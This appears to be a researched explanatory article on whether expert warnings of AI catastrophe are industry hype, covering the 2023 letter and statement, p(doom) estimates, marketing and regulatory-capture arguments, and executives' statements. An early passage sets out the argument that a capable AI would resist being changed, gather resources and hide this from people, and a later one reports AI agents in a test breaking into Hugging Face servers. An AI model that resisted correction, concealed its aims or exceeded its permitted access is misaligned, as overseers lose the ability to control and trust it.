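# Can expert warnings of AI catastrophe be discounted as technology-industry hype?

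## What does the hype objection say, and about whose warnings?

The hype objection is the claim that expert warnings of AI catastrophe deserve little or no weight because the people who give them gain from excitement about AI. AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, caused by AI. Many of those who warn of it work or used to work at frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The objection comes from both the left and the right. In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely writes that critics on the left popularized it and that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up variants. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 President Trump was insisting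 that the AI apocalypse is a "hoax".

The fear is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Engineers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so the goal it ends up pursuing may differ from the one they wanted. Even without malice, a capable system with almost any goal has reason to keep running, gather resources, prevent people from changing it, and hide all this until they can no longer stop it. Making a system more capable does not give it better values. If it can design its own successors, the gap between it and humans may open faster than anyone can respond. Richard Seymour sets out much of this reasoning in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but he rejects it. He argues that a language model has no goals of its own, only regular behaviour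 that researchers describe as goals, and that a description cannot cause anything.

People in the field often state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. These estimates vary widely, partly because people are answering different questions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects many of them. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method for training chatbots, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Emad Mostaque, founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, said 50 percent without specifying a period. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, think the danger is extreme but dislike the practice of quoting these numbers.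 They argue that a single figure doesn't show whether the speaker thinks the world can't prevent disaster or thinks it can but won't, and they compare the way Silicon Valley trades these numbers to trading baseball cards.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The warnings reached a wide public through two documents. One was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Besides extinction, they warned of propaganda, lost jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". Sara Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed early on, and the institute's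 site has since shown 31,810 signatures. Among the signatories, The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Mostaque, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Three DeepMind researchers also signed.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the frontier companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists, the two computer scientists who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors at Chinese universities, and people who study pandemics, climate and nuclear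 weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

Company leaders signed the statement, which asked nothing specific of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), no executives from the major AI companies had backed the March letter, which would have halted their main work for six months. That looks bad for them, though a person can fear a technology and still think a six-month pause useless. The hype objection appeared in the same article, published on the day of the statement. The article repeated the columnist Brian Merchant's point from March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power is good marketing for an executive like Altman. It also quoted the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who wondered whether the campaign had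 something to do with executives' calls for regulation.

### Warnings from before the companies

The worry is much older than the firms that now voice it. In 1951, Alan Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject).

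Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came close to the modern argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. Because a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing, he reasoned, they may learn too late that they should have turned it off. He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. He wrote that the makers of such a machine had better be sure, before they start it, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers because they assumed that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

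The feedback loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who argued that a machine that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Neither side can easily cite Good for support, since his paper, as Gizmodo notes, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

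Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI began. Some company founders also gave early warnings. Asked in 2011 about the chance of human extinction from badly made AI, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI formally began, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

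So the companies did not invent the idea to sell chatbots, but they could still have used it for that purpose. An essayist in Prospect argues that stories of rebellious creations, from *Frankenstein* to the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", prepared the public to believe the industry, and that the industry has taken full advantage of this.

### Who is warning

"The experts" are not one group, and what they stand to gain differs a good deal.

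| Position | Examples | Possible gains from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Executives of frontier companies | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Investment, the value of their shares, a hand in writing the rules |
| Current staff | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (extinction within a decade: above 10 percent) | Pay, shares, standing among colleagues |
| Former staff | Hinton (Google); Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI; 70 percent in 2023) | Public attention, book deals, new posts; any shares they kept |
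| Academics without equity in a frontier company | Bengio (about 20 percent in 2023) | Research money, reputation, influence |
| Campaigners | Yudkowsky, Soares; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (above 80 percent in 2023) | Donations, influence, book sales |

These groups overlap. Musk signed the March letter and soon afterwards, the Los Angeles Times reported, was backing a competitor to ChatGPT. People who have left a company can also have something to gain from their warnings. In *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, published in his newsletter Big Technology, Kantrowitz observes that there is a good career to be made in speaking out against AI companies. But a campaigner's interest is different from a company's, because a campaigner gains if people take the danger seriously and has no obvious use for a rise in OpenAI's valuation. The objection that warnings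 are meant to sell AI therefore fits Altman far better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants the companies to stop.

### The argument and its four versions

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs roughly like this:

1. The people who warn of AI catastrophe gain from excitement about AI.
2. Their warnings add to the excitement, since a technology that could end humanity must be a powerful one.
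3. People who gain from a claim tend to make it whether or not it is true.
4. So their warnings are little or no evidence of danger, and a listener may set them aside.

The first premise holds for some rows of the table and hardly at all for others. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, sums up the second as the claim that an AI that can wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. The objection depends most on the third premise. A warning counts for nothing only if the speaker would be just as likely to give it whether AI is safe or dangerous. If the speaker is even somewhat more likely to give it when AI is dangerous, the warning counts for something. The conclusion concerns only what the warnings are worth as evidence, so it doesn't follow that AI is safe, although critics often write as if it did.

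Critics also mean different things by "hype". The bluntest think the warnings are marketing by people who do not believe them. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, Roger McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, writes that the industry talked about existential risk to make AI seem inevitable and to escape blame for the harm it does. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, stresses the press coverage and the effect on investors. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports the investor Michael Burry's allegation of another motive, that a slowdown would protect the leading American firms from Chinese and open-source rivals. Private messages in which executives laughed at the danger would be strong evidence that the warnings are insincere, and so would warnings that came and went with the need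 for money. The charge is weaker if the same people said the same things before they had a product, say them in private, or lose something by saying them. The remarks by Legg and Altman count somewhat against it, though a man about to found an AI company has a stake in the matter. One employee of a frontier company told Lovely about discussing the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant" and usually finding genuine concern. That testimony is useful, but it is anonymous and comes from an insider.

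Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere but suspect motivated reasoning, in which people are drawn towards the conclusion they want. The Prospect essayist thinks the industry has told its myth of dangerous genius so well that it now seems to believe it. A writer in Fast Company Middle East has "no doubt" that most effective altruists, members of a movement for doing the most good with one's money and career, are earnestly alarmed. But the writer also thinks fear of AI helped them win back the respect they lost when their patron Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Seymour also accepts that those who warn are sincere, but he thinks the risk serves to justify building the technology, on the grounds that worse people will build it if conscientious people do not. Proof of sincerity does not answer this version of the objection, but comparing people with different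 stakes in AI can test it. If those with nothing to gain from AI's success are about as worried as those with shares in it, the shares are not causing the worry. A stake might also make people less worried, since few want to believe that their own work could kill everyone.

A third possibility is a selection effect, which requires neither dishonesty nor biased reasoning. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful may choose to work on it, while those who find the idea silly choose other careers. A reporter who asks AI researchers about their fears would then hear mostly from people who already believed in AI's power. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes a version of this complaint, saying that the probabilities come from a "very, very strange niche community" with little knowledge of the fields in which its members imagine the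 disaster starting. Press coverage can add a second layer of selection. The linguist Emily Bender objects that reporters treat industry insiders as the experts and put critics in a "sceptics box". The selection effect would be supported by evidence that recruits already held their views when they joined the field, or that equally well-informed outsiders were much less worried. People who joined for other reasons and became worried later, such as Bengio, are evidence against it. He had worked on neural networks for decades before he became a prominent voice on extinction in 2023, and he said that year that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry.

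The remaining version of the objection rests on the technology industry's record of overblown promises. A writer in New Lines Magazine says, "Last year, it was cryptocurrencies and NFTs, now it's AI", but concedes that AI has a lot more substance than NFTs, the digital collectibles of the 2021 boom. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a campaign against AI, recalls Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years and Mark Zuckerberg's that people would soon work and shop in the metaverse. This version depends on whether AI keeps doing what its makers said it would do, and hardly at all on the speakers' honesty. A financial bubble would not settle the question, because investors can overpay for a technology that works. McNamee, who expects AI's finances to endanger the whole economy, also lists hacks by AI systems among its present harms, and a product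 that breaks into other people's computers fails in a different way from a metaverse that few people use.

### Sincerity, bias and truth

Much of the dispute over AI warnings comes from mistaking conclusions about the people giving the warnings for conclusions about whether the danger is real. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to fail earns money if she believes him. He may be lying, or he may be honest but inclined to see rot after years of selling roofs. The roof could be rotten in either case, and the quickest way to find out is to have someone inspect it.

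Defenders of the warnings are mistaken when they treat sincerity as proof. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. Both statements could be true and those people could still be wrong. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*, says he has no doubt that they believe it, but recalls sincere doctors who promised him cures for cancer that never came. Critics also make a mistake when they show that a warning is good for business and treat it as refuted. Serazio avoids this mistake, arguing that the risks can be real and the talk of them can still be advertising, "intentional or not". Lovely thinks conflicts of interest alone do not discredit anyone.

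In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, as a good source on what people there think, but rejects his forecast as beyond his expertise. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a different kind of argument, which doesn't depend on AI researchers' motives. It argues that a rogue superintelligence would run into physical limits and that researchers would have several chances to step in before it got far.

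Sceptics can have motives too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive, although they say in the introduction that they will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics".

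## How could a warning of extinction help to sell AI?

Companies rarely tell the public that their product might kill everyone. Newport, a computer scientist, asks readers of *Dear AI Companies* to imagine a glossy report in which Ford warns that its F-150 pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did much the same when it published a report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He calls this habit "doom trolling".

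Ford would lose customers if it warned that its trucks might catch fire, so anyone who thinks the extinction warnings are a sales pitch has to explain why AI companies would profit from admitting a much greater danger. Part of the explanation may be who bears the risk. People can avoid the danger of driving a faulty truck by not buying one, but a runaway superintelligence would kill customers and everyone else alike, so cancelling a chatbot subscription makes nobody noticeably safer. A warning of extinction therefore gives buyers little reason to stay away. It might even help the seller by advertising the product's power, winning trust, bringing in rules that favour large firms, or drawing attention away from harm the industry already does.

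### Advertising the product's power

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He mainly meant scholars and journalists who believed companies' boasts and turned them into frightening predictions. Seymour, in Jacobin, applies the word to the companies' own staff, whose warnings also advertise how capable the software will be. An investor who discounts the danger can still pay for the capability. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem*, Bender likewise calls talk of extinction "a large distraction and a sales technique".

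The argument rests largely on how much money is at stake. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both eyeing trillion-dollar share listings, while AI is enormously expensive to build and its business model is still speculative. Investors who pay that much are counting on sales far larger than today's. Mint's *AI doomsaying* adds that AI has so far brought too few immediate business returns to satisfy investors, and that people notice bad news more than good. A publicist with few profits to point to might well prefer a story about dangerous agents to one about doing office work faster.

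A warning of extinction can help to sell AI only if it makes people think AI is more powerful, and they then buy it or invest in it for that reason. Some experimental evidence supports the first step. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to people in the United States and Britain. In two of their three studies, people who read about AI wiping out humanity rated it as more capable of doing so than people who read nothing, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But someone who thinks AI could cause a disaster may not think it could do useful work, such as bookkeeping. None of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured was a wish to use AI or invest in it.

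The evidence for the second step is weaker. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) ask whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom or followed it. They cite figures showing that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, so the boom and the warnings coincided. But they find no evidence that the warnings caused the boom. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people afraid. The order of events fits this explanation, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months before the open letter calling for a pause.

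Still, this argument relies on an absence of evidence. The paper is a philosophical analysis, with no study of investors. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. The paper's explanation is also compatible with a smaller effect, in which ChatGPT started the boom and the warnings added to it. Researchers might test this properly by tracking funding before and after prominent warnings, or by showing investors the same company prospectus with and without a warning.

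The industry's paid advertising offers little support for the theory. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials from recent years and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He describes commercials that invite viewers to have AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. So companies sell convenience in the advertising they pay for and script. A critic could reply that commercials are for households, while talk of extinction reaches investors free of charge through the news. That may be so, but the evidence for the theory would then have to come from how investors behave.

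The AI researcher David Krueger, who takes the danger seriously, accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. But in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, he told Canadian parliamentarians that the story that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades older than the companies. He said the executives are desperate because they think they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they want somebody to step in and defuse the race.

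### Winning trust by admitting a fault

Admitting a product's dangers can make its seller seem more honest about everything else, and the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson thinks AI executives have learned to use this effect. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, she cites studies going back to the 1940s which show that an argument is more persuasive if the speaker also concedes its weaknesses, especially when the audience is educated or sceptical. Researchers call this a two-sided message. She notes that Altman has long been candid in this way. While running his first start-up in his twenties, he told a Wall Street Journal reporter all about the privacy risks of its main product, and he later told a Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong".

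This mechanism has the best experimental support of the four, but the experiments fit warnings of extinction poorly. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled the research in 1999 and found that two-sided messages did better than one-sided ones if they rebutted the opposing points. Messages that only mentioned those points did no better than one-sided ones in advertising, and did worse elsewhere. A company that says its model can find dangerous software flaws, and then offers to help fix them, is admitting a danger and answering it, as the successful messages did. Evan Hubinger, however, said that Anthropic is trying to prevent human extinction and has not yet solved the problem, which concedes the worst possible fault without rebutting it.

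Candour has not made the industry popular either. Serazio calls AI a deeply unpopular technology, and Newport reacted to Anthropic's report with fury. AI companies might be even more disliked if they had promised that nothing could go wrong, but nobody has shown that.

### GPT-2 and Mythos

Critics most often cite two models that companies announced and then held back. In February 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because its researchers worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in stages over about nine months. It later told a US government agency that it had seen no significant misuse during that time, which gave it the confidence to publish the full model. According to Olson, the only result was that people became more curious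 about what OpenAI was building.

OpenAI's *Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though one that taught the company to release its systems step by step. Others who worked there at the time see it differently. Jack Clark, who later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay discussed by Willison (2024). He compares forecasting AI risks to betting on a market, where a person can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, objected to how the company was describing the launch and accused it of "rewriting" its AI safety history (Nolan, 2025).

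The GPT-2 episode is good evidence that OpenAI raised an alarm too early and got a lot of publicity from it, but weaker evidence that it planned to sell something. OpenAI had no product in 2019 (its first, a paid service built on GPT-3, came the following year), and it eventually released GPT-2 for free. It did need money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Perhaps the publicity helped, but evidence of that would have to come from the people who made the deal.

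In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers did not know about and so had had no days to fix. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* counts eleven, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Olson observed that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that outsiders with no access to the model could hardly tell how much of the warning was scaremongering. That is a real weakness of such announcements, though anyone could check OpenAI's warnings about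 GPT-2 once the company had released it.

The sharpest attack came from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, a competitor. He imagined Anthropic telling companies "We have built a bomb" and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also reports that he conceded some of the safety concerns are real. Altman had an obvious interest in belittling a rival's model, but he knows better than most people how customers react to such announcements. Two months later, his own company also restricted access to a new model. Tech Trenches' *Dario Altman* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to roughly twenty organisations, each of which the US government had approved individually.

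Later events supported the alarm over hacking more than the one over GPT-2. In July AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and press reports put the number of agents at 700. Seymour does not accept that the agents rebelled. As Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises him, OpenAI had connected them to tools and loosened their safety restrictions to see what they could do, and they did what it had set them up to do. Even if he is right, the agents still broke in. They were OpenAI's agents, so the episode does not prove Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but it does make a dangerous hacking model more plausible.

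GPT-2 and Mythos both raised fears of misuse, and neither case bears much directly on extinction. Mythos does illustrate Serazio's concession that a warning can be alarmist advertising and still be about a real risk. A list of flaws in everyone's software would impress customers because the flaws were real. Leigh Phillips made a similar argument in a reply to Seymour the day after Seymour's article appeared. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) urges the left to confront the dangers through unions and regulation instead of dismissing the alarm as criti-hype.

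### Rules that favour large firms

Altman's complaint about Mythos was also political. He said that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear is probably the best way to justify "control of AI, just us, because we're the trustworthy people". This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

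The usual model comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 described how Baptists and bootleggers both gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists wanted less drinking, and the bootleggers wanted the legal shops shut. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his version, the Baptists are sincere campaigners and the bootleggers are chief executives who hope that licences and safety rules will keep out start-ups and free, open-source models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a regulatory capture strategy. Both men had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks spoke for an administration that wanted fewer rules.

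The economic argument behind the charge is sound, because safety tests and lawyers cost about as much for a small company as for a large one, and the large one can spread the cost over far more customers. AI executives are also willing to try to cut off their rivals' funding. In October 2022, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that it release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on ordinary computers. He wrote in the email, which came out in a lawsuit and is quoted in Willison (2026), that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email clearly shows a motive to hinder rivals, but Altman proposed to do it by giving a model away, and he did not mention frightening anyone.

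Evidence that the warnings have produced such rules is mixed. The blogger at Tech Trenches thinks that in June 2026 Altman and Amodei got exactly the regime they had been asking for. An executive order of 2 June created a review described as voluntary, and GPT-5.6 was then released through an access list run by the government. However, a list of twenty approved customers limits OpenAI's own sales, and it protects the company from smaller competitors only if they have to go through the same process. Swoboda and colleagues recall an earlier case in which California's governor vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk that applied to the largest models. The governor objected that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller models which might prove just as disruptive. The bill would have most burdened the firms that are supposed to profit from the fear. The companies'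 lobbying record is a better test of the charge than their presumed motives.

Critics on the left often make a nearly opposite accusation, that fear has helped the companies to escape rules. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) points to a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. She repeated the wording of the one-sentence extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The EU nevertheless adopted the Act in 2024, including a duty to label deepfakes. Andreessen expects fear to bring strict rules that only the largest companies can afford, while Kayser-Bril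 expects it to keep the rules loose. Fear could have one effect in Washington and the other in Brussels, but a theory that counts both strict and loose rules as proof of capture is very hard to refute.

### Drawing attention from present harms

Bender also complains that the warnings distract people from present harms. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies are telling people to "look over here" so that nobody minds the environmental destruction and the exploited labour. Seymour's list of present harms, as Internazionale summarises it, includes employers who use the prospect of automation to hold down wages before any machine can do the work, and poorly protected systems that criminals can use for fraud and blackmail. A 2023 *Nature* editorial said people should "stop talking about tomorrow's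 AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and takes issue with it.

Kayser-Bril compares this with the tobacco industry's conduct. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that the government might act on the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have instead used talk of future harm to draw attention away from the evidence of present harm, which even the nuclear industry never tried. He thinks they probably did not plan this together and simply noticed that the story worked.

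The contrast with makers of cigarettes and nuclear reactors can also suggest that AI executives are sincere. If warning of catastrophe helped to sell products, it is strange that those industries never did it. AI executives may be unusual in believing what they say. Kayser-Bril's evidence of duplicity is also weaker than it looks. He says that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 kept to it. That is fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of the frontier companies had not signed the letter calling for the pause.

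Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants read five items about extinction, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious these outcomes would be.

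The extinction stories did not crowd out other worries about AI. In the first study, they raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Only one result favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for the number of tests they ran. The drop did not reappear when they repeated the question in the third and largest study, with 4,800 people. In every group of that study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than extinction.

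This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers forget about discrimination or lost jobs. But five headlines are very little compared with years of news coverage, and a survey respondent can worry about everything at once, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

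The evidence at that level is mostly examples. Kayser-Bril, who searched older policy documents, says that neither a 2016 American government paper nor a 2021 European one lists the collapse of society among AI's risks. By late 2023 the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, so the warnings plainly changed what politicians talked about. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the older subjects did not disappear. The governor who vetoed the catastrophe bill signed several others on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite work showing that public interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady and that organisations in the field have kept their funding. These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much more attention those harms would have had without the talk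 of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

The dispute over resources predates the 2023 statements. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that researchers on present harms accuse those who study extinction of having "hijacked" the conversation, taking regulators, academics and funders with them, and of recruiting staff for the companies that do the damage. Some extinction researchers deny that they are better funded. But Bristow and colleagues find that the two groups support many of the same policies, and that both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

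## Does what companies say and do fit the sales-pitch explanation?

If warnings of extinction are a way of selling AI, the companies that gain most from AI should warn the most, the warnings should peak when companies are raising funds, and companies that hope to shut out rivals through regulation should welcome strict rules. Executives can misjudge what sells, so one failed prediction would not refute this explanation, but if all three failed, it would explain very little.

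### The biggest winners warn least

Writing in *Obsolete* in December 2024, Lovely tested the first prediction by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. The chipmaker Nvidia had perhaps gained the most from the boom, with its value rising from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven when a *New Yorker* writer pressed him in 2023, and said he had never worried about it.

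Most of his peers sounded much the same. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that rivals humans in every area. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Andy Jassy, who now runs the company, wrote to shareholders about AI's benefits and did not mention extinction. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided the question. But Sundar Pichai of Google told an interviewer in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Musk was the only sitting head of a giant technology firm whom Lovely found saying outright that AI could end humanity.

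Reports of private conversations also fit the sales-pitch explanation poorly. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg feared that lawmakers would see companies like Facebook as dangerous. If Zuckerberg had thought of fear as free advertising, he would have had no reason to quiet Musk. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly thinks that AI could replace humanity, but he dismisses efforts to prevent it as "speciesist".

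Some of these men have since changed their views a little. Pichai said on a podcast in 2025 that the underlying risk was pretty high, though he expected people to rally against it, and Zuckerberg conceded that year that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Huang has not changed his view. In September 2026 he and Amodei appeared on the same day at a conference in San Francisco, where Amodei repeated a call to slow AI development. Huang advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He also said that no new rules were necessary and that companies should hold products back until they were sure of them, according to *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

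Critics can reply that companies in different markets need different pitches. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and loses sales if any of them slows down. Meta gave its models away for years, which strict rules might have made impossible. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Amodei has argued that they want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). A reader of Lovely's article added an example from a paper on open-source AI. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lobbied to keep open-source AI free of regulation, while OpenAI, in which Microsoft invests, argued against opening up the most powerful models, and either position could suit Microsoft.

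The reply is plausible, but it narrows the objection a good deal, from the claim that fear helps sell AI in general to the claim that it helps Anthropic, and perhaps OpenAI, market itself as the careful supplier of a dangerous product. The reply also makes the theory harder to test, since a critic can find some commercial advantage in almost anything an executive says.

### The timing of the warnings

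Altman's warnings became milder as his company grew. In June 2015, while setting up OpenAI, he said that AI would probably destroy the world, though there would be "great companies" first. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his old statement about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, note that the concerns he listed for Congress were matters such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He signed the extinction statement two weeks after the hearing, but that November he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, the only drawback he named was upheaval in the job market.

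Amodei has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could turn out, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". By September 2025 he was putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* explains that he was including severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems as well as threats to humanity's existence, so the figure is broader than a p(doom). In a long essay in January 2026 he listed AI companies among the dangers, which he found "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a positioning statement.

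Setting these statements beside the companies' fundraising gives a mixed picture.

| Date | Statement | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, almost wholly hopeful | OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round nine days later |
| October 2024 | Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, mostly hopeful | Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic six weeks later |
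| September 2025 | Amodei gives a 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome | Anthropic had raised $13 billion earlier that month |
| January 2026 | Amodei's long essay on AI's dangers | Anthropic closed a $30 billion round the next month |
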